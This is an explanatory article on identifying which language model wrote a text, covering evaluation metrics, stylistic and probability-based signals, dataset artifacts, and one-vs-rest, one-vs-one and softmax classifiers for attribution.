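# Identifying which language model wrote a text: one-vs-rest and other multi-class detectors

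## What does it mean to identify the source of a text?

Source attribution is the task of working out, from the words of a text, which of several possible sources produced it. The source may be a person or a particular large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model that produced a text is called its generator. The more familiar task of AI-text detection is narrower, since it only determines whether a human or a machine wrote the text. *Attribution and Obfuscation of Neural Text Authorship* (Uchendu, Le and Lee, 2023) treats detection as the special case of attribution with two candidate authors.

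A developer can plant a statistical pattern, known as a watermark, in its model's output and look for it later to identify text the model wrote. Kumarage, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey of AI-generated Text Forensic Systems* that watermarking depends on the cooperation of whoever builds or hosts the model, and that people who run a model for malicious ends have little reason to cooperate. Attribution from the text alone doesn't require their cooperation.

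Much of the demand for attribution comes from people tracing misuse. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts with harmful or misleading text, where investigators who know that a machine wrote it may still need to find the model or provider. According to Kumarage and colleagues, even knowing the class of model helps when investigating influence campaigns, because it can suggest the budget and expertise of the people running them. Attribution can also help detect distillation, the training of one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). A developer that suspects a rival of copying can check whose style the rival's model has picked up, and Ko and colleagues recovered the known teacher of every distilled model they examined. They also list academic misconduct, though the case for attribution looks weaker there because a university mostly cares whether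 the student wrote the essay. The name of the chatbot matters mainly if the rules allow one tool and forbid another.

### From two answers to several

A detector is a classifier, a program that sorts items into a fixed set of classes. Its builders train it on texts of known origin, and it learns which features, or measurable properties of a text, go with which class. A feature can be as simple as average sentence length or the number of commas per hundred words. Neural networks form their own features during training, and those are usually much harder to describe. For a new text, the classifier outputs a confidence between 0 and 1, and a threshold turns that number into a verdict.

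Suppose a detector gives an essay a confidence of 0.7 for "machine". It flags the essay if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.9. Raising the threshold reduces false accusations against human writers but lets more machine text through, so the right setting depends on which mistake is worse. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, argue that for teachers and prize juries a false accusation is far worse than a miss.

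With more than two sources, one number no longer does the job. A confidence of 0.7 for "machine" leaves 0.3 for "human", and that is the whole story. Now suppose a text gets 0.05 for human, 0.45 for GPT, 0.15 for Claude and 0.35 for Gemini. GPT comes out on top, yet more than half of the confidence lies elsewhere. Someone has to decide whether a lead like that is enough to name GPT or whether the detector should abstain, that is, decline to name a source. (The four numbers may come from a single classifier or, in the one-vs-rest scheme, from a separate yes-or-no detector for each source.)

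A detector that chooses among *k* sources can also make more kinds of error: *k*(*k* − 1), or 12 for four sources, compared with two for a binary detector. Crediting a person's essay to Claude is usually much more serious than crediting a Claude essay to GPT, because it accuses the person of not having written it. Huang, Chen and Shu (2024), in *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs*, report that LLMs typically use a less diverse vocabulary than people do. This helps to separate machines from humans, but it can't separate Claude from Gemini if all the candidate models share the habit. Attribution needs features on which the models differ, and Huang and colleagues describe these differences as often subtle.

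Kumarage and colleagues write detection and attribution as functions of a text *X*. Detection is *d*(*X*) → {0, 1}, with 1 for machine-written and 0 for human. Attribution is *a*(*X*) → {0, 1, …, *k* − 1}, where each label stands for one of *k* known generators and none stands for a human. Some attribution tests do leave out humans, on the assumption that the text is already known to be machine-written; Ko and colleagues score attribution among five model families this way. The 2023 survey by Uchendu and colleagues includes a human among the possible authors in its definition, which is closer to the situation of a reader who doesn't know where a text came from.

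### Developer, family and version

The question "Which model wrote this?" can be answered at several levels of detail. Desai and colleagues prompt chatbots to name the developer, the model family (the successive models a developer releases under one name) and the specific version. For a text by Claude Opus 5.5, the full answer is Anthropic, Claude, Opus 5.5. Because the levels are nested, a detector that outputs "Claude Fable 5.2" for that text is right about the developer and family but wrong about the version. For GPT, Claude and Gemini, identifying the developer is nearly the same as identifying the family. The difference matters when a company has several families, as Google does with Gemini and its open-weight Gemma models.

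Ko and colleagues try to identify the model family. In their notation, the GPT family is an open-ended set that includes GPT-3, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, and the correct label for text from any member is "GPT". This is practical because retraining a detector at each release takes substantial resources, and a family label can still be correct for a version that appeared after training ended, which a version label can't.

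Other researchers define sources more narrowly. *MultiGhostBench* (Greco, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark (a standard test set) of 928 machine-written books in six languages, treats Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash as two sources. A detector that confuses the two loses points on this benchmark but would lose none under family-level scoring. Kumarage and colleagues describe work that uses much broader categories, separating only "proprietary" from "open-source" models. An accuracy figure for attribution is hard to interpret without knowing how broadly the sources were defined.

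### Why all humans share one label

Researchers usually put all human writers in a single class. Huang and colleagues call this common practice and explain that human writing covers a wider range of style and proficiency than machine writing. In *TURINGBENCH*, Uchendu, Ma and colleagues (2021) saw this range when they plotted texts from 20 sources by their psychological and linguistic vocabulary. The human texts spread across the whole plot, while each machine's texts clustered in small areas.

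This seems only a half-convincing reason for merging all humans into one class, since a class of varied texts ought to be harder to learn than a class of similar ones. The stronger reason is probably that nobody can collect training texts from every person who might have written an essay. Huang and colleagues consider the merger an oversimplification that future work should undo, and they describe one set-up with seven human classes and three LLM classes. Desai and colleagues go further and ask chatbots to name the individual writer, which they call a far more open-ended task.

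Merging all human writers into one class means that the class has to cover people who were absent from the detector's training data, whereas the GPT class has to cover only one company's models. Almost all the human text a detector is used on comes from such people.

Researchers also disagree about who wrote a text when a person drafts it and a model polishes it. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a model as machine prose, and in one of their datasets the lightest edits change a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram, a commercial detector, labels a text "AI-assisted" only if the editing exceeds a set amount. A detector that labels a lightly polished essay as human can therefore be wrong under the first convention and right under the second.

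### The confusion matrix and the scores it yields

Researchers present the results of an attribution test in a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each true source and one column for each predicted source. The example below uses invented figures for 100 texts from each of four sources.

| True source | Named human | Named GPT | Named Claude | Named Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | **95** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
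| GPT | 2 | **90** | 3 | 5 |
| Claude | 1 | 9 | **84** | 6 |
| Gemini | 2 | 18 | 8 | **72** |
| All texts | 100 | 120 | 96 | 84 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal. They add up to 341 of 400, an accuracy of 85%, where blind guessing would get 25%.

Recall for GPT is the share of GPT's texts that the detector credited to GPT, which is 90 of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of "GPT" verdicts that were right, which is 90 of 120, or 75%. The detector finds most GPT texts partly because it names GPT too readily, and it makes this mistake most often with Gemini's texts. The F1 score combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), an average that is closer to the lower of the two. For GPT it is 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / 1.65, or about 0.82.

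The false-positive rate for GPT is the share of texts from other sources that the detector wrongly credited to GPT. In this table, the detector made that error on 30 of the 300 texts that GPT didn't write, so the rate is 10%. Those 30 errors are a quarter of its 120 GPT verdicts, so only three in four of those verdicts are right, not the nine in ten a reader might expect from a 10% false-positive rate.

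| Source | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 95% | 95% | 0.95 | 1.7% |
| GPT | 75% | 90% | 0.82 | 10% |
| Claude | 88% | 84% | 0.86 | 4% |
| Gemini | 86% | 72% | 0.78 | 4% |

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the four F1 scores, which is 0.85 here. Greco and colleagues use it because it gives every generator equal weight. In this balanced example it is almost equal to accuracy, but the two can differ widely. If the test had 1,000 human texts instead of 100 and every row's percentages stayed the same, accuracy would rise to 92%, because human texts are easy to identify and would now make up most of the test. Macro-F1 would fall to 0.82, because more human texts would be mislabelled as GPT, Claude or Gemini.

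In the literature on detection, the term "false-positive rate" has a narrower meaning. Huang and colleagues define it as the share of human texts that a detector labels as machine-written. In the first table that rate is 5 of 100, or 5%, which matches none of the four rates in the second table.

The same matrix also shows how much harder attribution is than detection. If we merge the three model columns into one "machine" answer, the detector is right on 95 human texts and 295 machine texts, or 390 of 400 (97.5%). Of the 59 errors it made before merging, 49 confused one model with another.

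### Closed-set and open-set tests

That example is a closed-set test, because every text came from a source with its own column. In an open-set test, some texts come from sources that were not in the detector's training data. The distinction comes from the study of human authorship. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) also separates attribution, which picks the most likely author from a set of candidates, from verification, which decides whether a given author wrote the text.

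If we add 100 texts by a fifth model, say Llama, to the example, a detector with only four possible answers must attribute all of them to the wrong model. If it attributes 60 to GPT, the precision of its GPT verdicts drops from 75% to 50%, since only 90 of 180 are now correct. GPT's recall stays at 90%, so recall alone would not show the drop in precision.

An open-set test therefore has to give credit for correctly not naming a generator. Greco and colleagues hold out one of their five generators at a time, train on the other four and set a confidence threshold below which the detector names none of them. A result below the threshold counts as a missed attribution if the text comes from a known generator and as a correct rejection if it comes from the held-out one. They use the same threshold for every test because in practice nobody would know beforehand whether a text came from a familiar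 source.

A new model from a known family falls between the two cases. The detector was not trained on the model's text, but its labels still allow it to identify the correct family. If the family is also new, the only correct response is to decline to attribute the text.

### Early history

Attribution is much older than language models. In a classic 1963 study, Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used the rates of common words to decide whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison wrote the disputed *Federalist* papers. For decades afterwards, the candidate authors were nearly always people.

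In *Authorship Attribution for Neural Text Generation* (2020), Uchendu, Le and colleagues gave the headlines of about a thousand news articles to eight generators, including GPT-2 and Grover, and added the journalists' own articles as a ninth source. They posed three problems: whether two texts had the same origin, whether a human or a machine wrote a text, and which candidate wrote it. A random forest, a simple method that takes a vote among many decision trees, did best on the third problem. It used linguistic features such as word counts and commas, reached an average F1 of 0.90 and beat every neural network in the comparison. In their 2023 survey, Uchendu and colleagues attributed this result to the small dataset.

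TuringBench followed in 2021 with 168,612 articles and 20 labels, one for humans and 19 for generators, five of which were variants of GPT-2. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time. This time a fine-tuned neural network, RoBERTa, scored highest, with an F1 of 0.81. Uchendu and colleagues also asked crowd workers the easier question of whether an article was machine-written. They were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Those generators are long obsolete, but by late 2026 Desai and colleagues found that the best chatbots could name the right developer for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

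## What in a text reveals which model wrote it?

The random forest that won in 2020 used counts of words and commas, while the RoBERTa network that won on TuringBench a year later learned its own features. Detectors still use both sorts of evidence. The signals fall into four kinds: the sequences of words and characters in a text, measurements of its style, the probabilities that a second language model assigns to the text's words, and the representations that a neural network learns during training.

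### Word and character sequences

An *n*-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or characters. "Based on the" is a word 3-gram, and a dash with a space on each side is a character 3-gram. A detector learns from its training data which *n*-grams are associated with each source, then counts the *n*-grams in a new text.

Raw counts give the most weight to words such as "the", so builders often use TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) weights. The weight of a term in a text is *tf* × log(*N*/*df*), where *tf* is the number of times the term occurs in that text, *N* is the number of texts in the collection and *df* is the number that contain the term. In a collection of 1,000 texts, a word that occurs in every text gets a weight of log 1, or zero, while a word that occurs in only ten gets log 100, or about 4.6, for each use. Many programs add a constant so that common words keep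 some weight.

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features, on the TF-IDF weights of single words and word pairs. It correctly identified which of five chatbots had written a text 85.5% of the time. The most distinctive phrases were mostly connective, such as "certainly" and "overall" for ChatGPT and "according to" and "based on" for Claude. The very common words "the", "and", "to" and "of" were also much rarer in Claude's texts than in the other chatbots' texts.

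### Measured style

For this kind of signal, the detector's builder chooses in advance what to measure, such as sentence length, comma frequency or vocabulary range. Each text becomes a short list of numbers that a person can inspect.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, tested how well 25 such measures separate 18 language models. For each measure they computed three average differences: between two answers by one model to the same prompt (*D*_intra), between answers by two models to the same prompt (*D*_inter), and between answers picked at random from the whole pool (*D*_random). They combined these as

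*N* = (*D*_random − *D*_inter) / (*D*_random − *D*_intra).

If *N* is 1, two models differ no more than one model differs from itself, so the measure is useless for attribution. If *N* is 0, two models' answers to the same prompt differ as much as a random pair of answers.

| Measure | *N* |
|---|---|
| Stock closing | 0.10 |
| Stock opening | 0.12 |
| Use of headers | 0.24 |
| Lexical diversity | 0.33 |
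| Response length | 0.43 |
| Readability | 0.57 |
| Mix of function words | 0.70 |
| Mix of emotions | 0.80 |

Function words ("of", "upon", "while") are the kind of common word that distinguished Hamilton's writing from Madison's, but they identify models rather poorly. The best measures concern how a chatbot opens and closes its reply. These are less useful to a detector when someone pastes a chatbot's essay into a document, because that person will usually delete "Certainly! Here is your essay". Punctuation is more likely to remain. Three of the chatbots that Desai and colleagues tested linked GPT with curly quotation marks and Claude with spaced dashes.

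### Token statistics from a second language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text before that position. Someone building a detector can run an existing text through a language model and record these probabilities without generating anything. The model used for this need not be one of the models that might have written the text, and a small one such as GPT-2 is sufficient.

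Let *pᵢ*(*v*) be the probability that the second model gives to token *v* at position *i*, and let *tᵢ* be the actual token at that position. Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025) illustrate the usual statistics with an example in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*. After "The sun", a model gives 0.40 to "is", 0.25 to "was", 0.20 to "also", 0.10 to "shines", 0.03 to "beautiful" and 0.02 to all other tokens combined. Suppose the writer wrote "also".

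| Statistic | Formula | Value for "also" |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | log *pᵢ*(*tᵢ*) | −1.61 |
| Rank | number of tokens *v* with *pᵢ*(*v*) ≥ *pᵢ*(*tᵢ*) | 3 |
| Entropy | −Σᵥ *pᵢ*(*v*) log *pᵢ*(*v*) | 1.45 |

Log-likelihood and rank measure how predictable the writer's choice was. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the possible next words, so it would be 1.45 at this position whichever word came next. That figure counts "everything else" as one token.

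A detector must summarize these values over the whole text, most simply by averaging them. GLTR, an early detection tool, instead counts how many tokens rank in the top 10, the top 100 and the top 1,000, as Bethany, Wherry and colleagues (2024) describe in *Deciphering Textual Authenticity*. Greco and colleagues trained logistic regressions on average rank, average entropy and GLTR's rank groups to identify the generator of a book. The TRACE fingerprint, which Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Who Wrote the Book?*, records how rank or entropy changes from one token to the next.

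Averaged token statistics seem better suited to detecting machine-written text than to identifying which model wrote it. Ko and colleagues compared methods on text from five model families, with the same subjects and model versions in training and test. Five methods based on token statistics were right for 44% to 76% of texts, while four that learned their own representations all reached about 99.5%. This is probably because two models can write equally predictable prose in different words, and an average doesn't preserve those word choices.

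### Learned representations

An encoder is a neural network that turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are encoders pretrained on large collections of text. To build a detector from one, researchers add a final layer with one output per source and fine-tune the network on labelled texts, adjusting its weights whenever its answer differs from the label. Bethany and colleagues instead trained a classifier on embeddings from the encoder of an older model, T5. The classifier identified the right generator 93.6% of the time.

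Contrastive training works on distances between texts. La Cava, Costa and Tagarelli (2024), in *Is Contrasting All You Need?*, train an encoder on groups of three texts: an anchor *a*, a text *p* from the same source and a text *n* from a different one. The loss for each group, which training tries to reduce, is

max(*d*(*a*, *p*) − *d*(*a*, *n*) + *λ*, 0),

where *d* is the distance between two embeddings and *λ* is a margin. Suppose that *d*(*a*, *p*) is 0.4, *d*(*a*, *n*) is 0.6 and the margin is 0.5. The text from the other source is already farther away, but only by 0.2, so the loss is 0.3 and training keeps pushing the two apart. It reaches zero once the gap is at least 0.5.

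After training, each source's texts should form a cluster. La Cava and colleagues average the embeddings in each cluster to get its centre, or centroid, and assign a new text to the source with the nearest centroid. On TuringBench, their method beat every other method then on the leaderboard.

Researchers can find out which features a network has learned by destroying part of the information in the texts and measuring how much its accuracy drops.

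### Taking the texts apart

Sun and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and collected 11,000 responses from each. They fine-tuned an encoder on 10,000 responses per model and tested it on the remaining 1,000. The classifier identified the right model for 97.1% of the test responses, compared with 20% for random guessing. BERT, an older encoder, reached 91.1%.

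They repeated the test with four smaller open-weight models, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, and got 96.3% accuracy. When they trained this classifier on responses to one collection of prompts and tested it on another, it was 88% to 99% accurate. Models from the same family were much harder to separate. Among four sizes of Qwen 2.5, the classifier was right 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

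They then altered the responses of the five chatbots in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered set.

| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original responses | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Paraphrase | 91.4% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the words blanked out | 73.1% |
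| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |

Word choice evidently provides most of the signal, since shuffling the words after removing punctuation lowered accuracy by only about six points. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the classifier still got nearly 92% right on Chinese translations, which contain no English phrases such as "based on". Sun and colleagues conclude that the models' texts also differ in content. Some of that 92% may come from length and layout, which a translation largely preserves. The one-paragraph summaries are better evidence for their conclusion, because they remove most of the layout and accuracy was still almost three times the guessing rate.

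Each classifier was trained on texts altered in the same way as its test texts, so these figures show that a trace of the source remains after rewriting. They do not prove that attribution survives paraphrasing, because a detector trained only on original texts might miss that trace completely.

Sun and colleagues also truncated the responses. The first token alone gave about 50% accuracy, which fits Qiu and colleagues' finding about openings. Accuracy levelled off after about 256 tokens. When they told the four open-weight models to write plain text without lists or bold type, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%.

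### Likelihood tests that need no training

If the candidate models themselves are available, a tester can do without training data. The idea is to ask each candidate how probable it makes the text. Radvand and colleagues compute the log-perplexity of a text of *N* tokens under a candidate *A*,

*l_A* = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log *pᵢ^A*(*tᵢ*),

which is the average log-likelihood with its sign reversed, now under a suspect's own probabilities. They compute it for every candidate and attribute the text to the one with the lowest value.

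Comparing the probabilities that candidate models assign to a text identifies its source more reliably when the text is longer. Suppose *A* wrote the text and *B* is the only other candidate. At each token, the test computes the log-probability under *A* minus the log-probability under *B*. Some of these differences will be negative, but their expected value is positive whenever the two models' probabilities differ (it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are). The test picks *B* only if the average difference over the whole text is negative, which becomes less likely as the number of tokens grows.

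Radvand and colleagues prove that the probability of error has an upper bound that shrinks exponentially with the number of tokens, *N*. If 100 extra tokens cut such a bound to a tenth, 200 cut it to a hundredth. The proof is difficult because each token depends on all the earlier ones, so the usual theorems about averages of independent draws don't apply. The result assumes that the models differ by some minimum amount per token. The test needs more text when two models are more similar, and no amount of text would be enough to tell identical models apart.

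They also give a test for whether a particular model *A* wrote a text when the other possible sources are unknown. It compares the text's log-perplexity under *A* with *A*'s average entropy over the same positions. If *A* wrote the text, the two values should be nearly equal, so the test attributes the text to *A* when they differ by less than a chosen tolerance. Halving the tolerance makes the test stricter but requires about four times as much text to keep the same guarantee against missing text that *A* wrote.

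In their attribution experiments, Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon and Qwen each continued 500 news articles and 500 Wikipedia passages for 300 tokens. For each model, the test wrongly attributed at most 2% of the other models' texts to it. The test missed at most 4% of each model's own texts, except for Llama 3's, of which it missed 14% of the news texts and 10% of the Wikipedia texts. Llama 2 and Llama 3 were the only two models in the experiment from the same family.

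The main obstacle is access. Open-weight models reveal their token probabilities and some commercial services report them, but Anthropic's interface for Claude doesn't. A tester can estimate the missing probabilities by sampling the model repeatedly at every position, and about 1,000 samples per position were nearly as good as the exact values in most of the settings that Radvand and colleagues tried. That is a lot of queries for one essay. The probabilities also depend on the prompt, which an investigator rarely has. In these experiments the prompt was the first 30 tokens of the original article, a much easier situation than an essay written to unknown instructions. (ATLAS, the method of Ko and colleagues, avoids the need for access by training a substitute for each model family.)

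Canonne, Pote and Sarkar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models*, use the same kind of access to test a whole collection of computer code. Their tool, Anubis, draws samples from the suspect model, sorts both the samples and the collection into groups by their probability under that model, and checks whether the groups match. With about 2,000 samples, it could usually distinguish a collection that came mostly from the suspect model from one that contained little of its code. This could help a company audit its code base, but it doesn't identify who wrote a particular file.

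### Why models differ

Bethany and colleagues attribute the differences between models' texts to training data and architecture, because patterns in the data reappear in the output and design choices such as the number of layers affect what a model learns from them. This is plausible, but it leaves open which factor matters most. Experiments suggest that it is the later stages of training, when developers teach a model to answer as an assistant.

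The first of those stages is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart then fell from 96.5% to 59.8% (guessing gets 50%). They also fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen base model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's. A classifier separated the two copies with 98.9% accuracy, although they had the same architecture and earlier training.

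Qiu and colleagues compared successive training stages of two open models and likewise found that distinctive openings, closings and formatting appeared during supervised fine-tuning. The next stage, training on preferences between answers, made the models' content more similar but their openings and closings more different.

If style comes largely from example answers, a distilled model should resemble its teacher. This could explain some of the errors Desai and colleagues recorded. Their three best detectors attributed nearly all texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude, and Anthropic has publicly accused Moonshot of distilling Claude.

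### Are the models converging?

Attribution would get harder every year if all models were drifting towards one style. Qiu and colleagues trace this worry to a 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues, which described an "Artificial Hivemind" of models giving similar answers. They also trace it to later work by Patel and colleagues, who found that the distance between different models' embeddings had fallen since 2023.

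Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that much of the measured convergence between answers to the same prompt reflects the shared task. They argue that the fair comparison is with answers to that prompt that express different ideas.

Qiu and colleagues accept that the embeddings are close, with an *N* of 0.905, the highest of their 25 measures. But general-purpose embeddings like these mainly capture what a text is about. On BLEU, which measures overlap in wording, *N* was only 0.341. They also followed five open-weight families from 2024 to 2026. The embedding distance between families fell by 10%, but the families moved apart on 14 of the 21 measures where the distance between them changed significantly. The gap in stock closings grew by 169% and the gap in lexical diversity by 78%. Over the same period, each model's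 own answers became more alike on most measures.

This is close to ideal for attribution, since a source is easiest to recognise when its texts are similar to one another and different from everyone else's. Similar content makes attribution only a little harder as long as the wording stays distinct. But the evidence comes from small open-weight models answering English prompts, and Qiu and colleagues warn that large proprietary systems may behave differently.

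### When a detector learns an accident of the dataset

A classifier uses whatever separates the classes in its training data, including things that have nothing to do with writing. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, found such a difference in three widely used collections of scientific abstracts, all built for distinguishing human from machine text. The human abstracts kept the line breaks from their source files, while the machine abstracts were taken directly from a model's interface and were mostly unbroken blocks. In one collection, a rule that labels any abstract containing a double space as human is right 99% of the time.

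Voznyuk and Grabovoy then re-wrapped the lines of machine-written abstracts to look like the human ones, without changing a word. One public detector reversed between 42% and 58% of its correct verdicts, even after they subtracted the reversals that a placebo edit caused. (It had caught fewer than half of these abstracts in the first place.)

Whether a detector can exploit the fault depends on its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. RoBERTa, whose tokenizer preserves line breaks, scored a macro-F1 of at least 0.995 on all three collections, while DeBERTa, whose tokenizer discards them, scored between 0.69 and 0.77. RoBERTa lost this advantage on four collections without the fault, where it scored 0.333, the result of giving the same answer every time. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy standardised spaces, line breaks, quotation marks and dashes before training, RoBERTa's average score on those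 four rose to 0.652. Its score on the three faulty collections fell by 0.225, and most of that lost score had probably come from the fault rather than from recognising machine prose.

The same thing can easily happen in attribution. If a researcher collects GPT's texts through a programming interface and copies Gemini's from a web page, the classifier may learn to distinguish the collection methods. If one model wrote mostly news and another mostly fiction, it may learn the topic. Shetty and colleagues showed that a general-purpose embedding grouped machine-written books by genre, not by generator. The usual safeguard is to give every model the same prompts, as Sun and colleagues did. Ko and colleagues also set one target length for all models and dropped any prompt unless every model family's answer passed their filters.

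Shetty and colleagues cleaned their books by removing non-ASCII characters, curly quotation marks and leftover markers such as "END". They also cut 1,500 tokens from each end, where titles and author names tend to appear, and searched the rest for frequently repeated phrases that might be boilerplate.

Some of what they removed was probably real evidence, since curly quotation marks are one of the habits that chatbots associate with GPT. But cleaning seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, removing all punctuation and formatting lowered it by two percentage points. Cleaning also means that a word processor can't affect the detector's result by changing those marks.

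Cleaning the data can't remove every accidental pattern, because builders can only remove the shortcuts they suspect. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), a study of human-or-machine detectors, reports that the features that best separated the classes in familiar data were also the ones most easily disrupted by changes in subject, formatting or length. High accuracy on held-out texts from the same collection doesn't rule out a shortcut, because those texts contain the same accidental patterns as the training data.

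## How does one-vs-rest classification work?

A yes-or-no detector can use any of these signals, but it separates only two classes. One-vs-rest classification handles more than two classes by training a separate yes-or-no detector for each source.

Suppose a builder has 1,000 texts each from humans, GPT, Claude and Gemini. To train the GPT detector, the builder labels the 1,000 GPT texts as positive and the other 3,000 as negative. For the Claude detector, the builder uses the same 4,000 texts but labels Claude's as positive and the rest, including GPT's, as negative. The builder trains the human and Gemini detectors in the same way.

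A new text *x* goes through all four detectors, and the system names the source whose detector gives the highest confidence. If *fᵢ*(*x*) is the confidence of the detector for source *i*, the rule is

answer = arg maxᵢ *fᵢ*(*x*),

where "arg max" means the *i* that gives the largest value. Here are invented confidences for two texts.

| | Human | GPT | Claude | Gemini | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
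| Text A | 0.02 | **0.81** | 0.10 | 0.64 | 1.57 |
| Text B | 0.06 | 0.11 | **0.20** | 0.08 | 0.45 |

The totals differ from one because each detector scores the text independently. Text A looks like GPT's work and somewhat like Gemini's. The rule assigns Text B to Claude, although all four detectors give their own source a low score, and a system that can abstain would probably do so. The rule also relies on a score of 0.81 meaning the same thing from every detector, which usually requires calibration.

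Each detector trains on three negative examples for every positive one. It could classify 75% of its training texts correctly by labelling every text negative, or 95% with 20 sources. Builders often correct this imbalance by giving the positive examples more weight or using fewer negative ones. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text*, Gromadzki, Wróblewska and Kaliska (2026) drew half of each detector's training tokens from the model it had to recognise and half from all other sources. This balancing makes a detector's confidences too high in ordinary use. If only a quarter of the texts it classifies come from its source, a confidence of 0.5 should be 0.25.

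### Pairs of sources, or a single classifier

One-vs-one classification trains a detector for every pair of sources, which makes *k*(*k* − 1)/2 detectors for *k* sources, or six for four. Each is trained on a balanced set of 2,000 texts, half from each source. For a new text, each detector votes for one of its two sources, and the source with the most votes wins. If all three detectors that involve Claude are correct on a Claude text, Claude is certain to win, because no other source can get more than two votes. The GPT-or-Gemini detector also votes on that text, although neither model wrote it.

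A softmax classifier is a single model that computes a score *zᵢ* for each source and turns the scores into probabilities:

*pᵢ* = e^*zᵢ* / Σⱼ e^*zⱼ*.

The probabilities always add up to one. This design is common in recent attribution work. For example, Greco and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT encoder with one output per generator.

| | One-vs-rest | One-vs-one | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers for 4 sources | 4 | 6 | 1 |
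| Training texts for each | 4,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Texts processed per training pass | 16,000 | 12,000 | 4,000 |
| Classifiers for 20 sources | 20 | 190 | 1 |

For neural networks, training time grows roughly in proportion to the number of texts, so softmax takes the least computation to train of the three. It also takes the least to run, because a new text passes through one network instead of four or six. Scikit-learn's *Multiclass and multilabel algorithms*, a page from the manual of a popular programming library, describes one-vs-one as usually slower than one-vs-rest but sometimes the better choice for methods that scale badly with the amount of data. If training time grows with the square of the number of texts, training four one-vs-rest detectors on 4,000 texts each takes a total of 64 million units of time, while training six one-vs-one detectors on 2,000 texts each takes a total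 of 24 million.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so they don't show whether all the scores are low. If a text gets −5 for human, −2 for GPT, −3 for Claude and −4 for Gemini, softmax gives GPT a probability of 0.64. Four separate detectors with the same scores would convert each score independently, using 1/(1 + e^−*z*), and the GPT detector's confidence would be 0.12. The lower figure is more informative if none of the four wrote the text. This is probably the best argument for one-vs-rest in attribution, but it depends on the detectors giving low scores to unfamiliar writing, which their training doesn't guarantee.

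### A source that lies between two others

A linear detector adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. With a single feature, this is one cut along a line. If GPT used 2 commas per hundred words, Claude 5 and Gemini 8, a cut at 3.5 would separate GPT from the rest and a cut at 6.5 would separate Gemini, but no single cut would put Claude on one side and both of the others on the other. With equal numbers of texts from each model, the best Claude detector of this kind would be right on two-thirds of them, the same as a detector that always answers no.

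One-vs-one avoids this problem because each of its detectors only has to separate two sources. A linear softmax classifier can avoid it too. If *c* is the comma rate, the classifier can give GPT a score of 0, Claude *c* − 3.5 and Gemini 2*c* − 10. At *c* = 5 the scores are 0, 1.5 and 0, so it predicts Claude. It predicts GPT when *c* is below 3.5 and Gemini when *c* is above 6.5.

Daniely, Sabato and Shalev-Shwartz (2012) prove a general version of this in *Multiclass Learning Approaches*. On any data, the best classifier that picks the highest of *k* linear scores makes no more errors than the best one-vs-rest system built from linear detectors, and on some data it makes fewer. The best one-vs-one system does at least as well as that classifier, but it has more weights to learn. With 10,000 word features and 20 sources, one-vs-rest and softmax each need about 200,000 weights, while one-vs-one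 needs 1.9 million. Daniely and colleagues therefore recommend one-vs-one only when training examples are very plentiful.

Their proof applies to detectors that answer only yes or no. Comparing the detectors' confidences can still identify the source in the middle. If that source is Claude and its detector finds no useful cut, the detector would give every text a confidence of about 0.33, Claude's share of the texts. The GPT and Gemini detectors would both give a Claude text a confidence near zero, so the system would still choose Claude. But a system that abstains when the highest confidence is below 0.5 would never choose Claude.

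With thousands of features, a source is less likely to lie directly between the others, and a neural network can draw a curved boundary around it if it does. The problem therefore matters most for simple detectors with few features.

### Human or machine first

Some developers use two stages, where one classifier decides whether a human or a machine wrote the text and a second identifies the model. They can then set a strict threshold for calling a text machine-written, so that fewer human writers are wrongly flagged, without changing how the second classifier tells the models apart. The two stages can also use different features.

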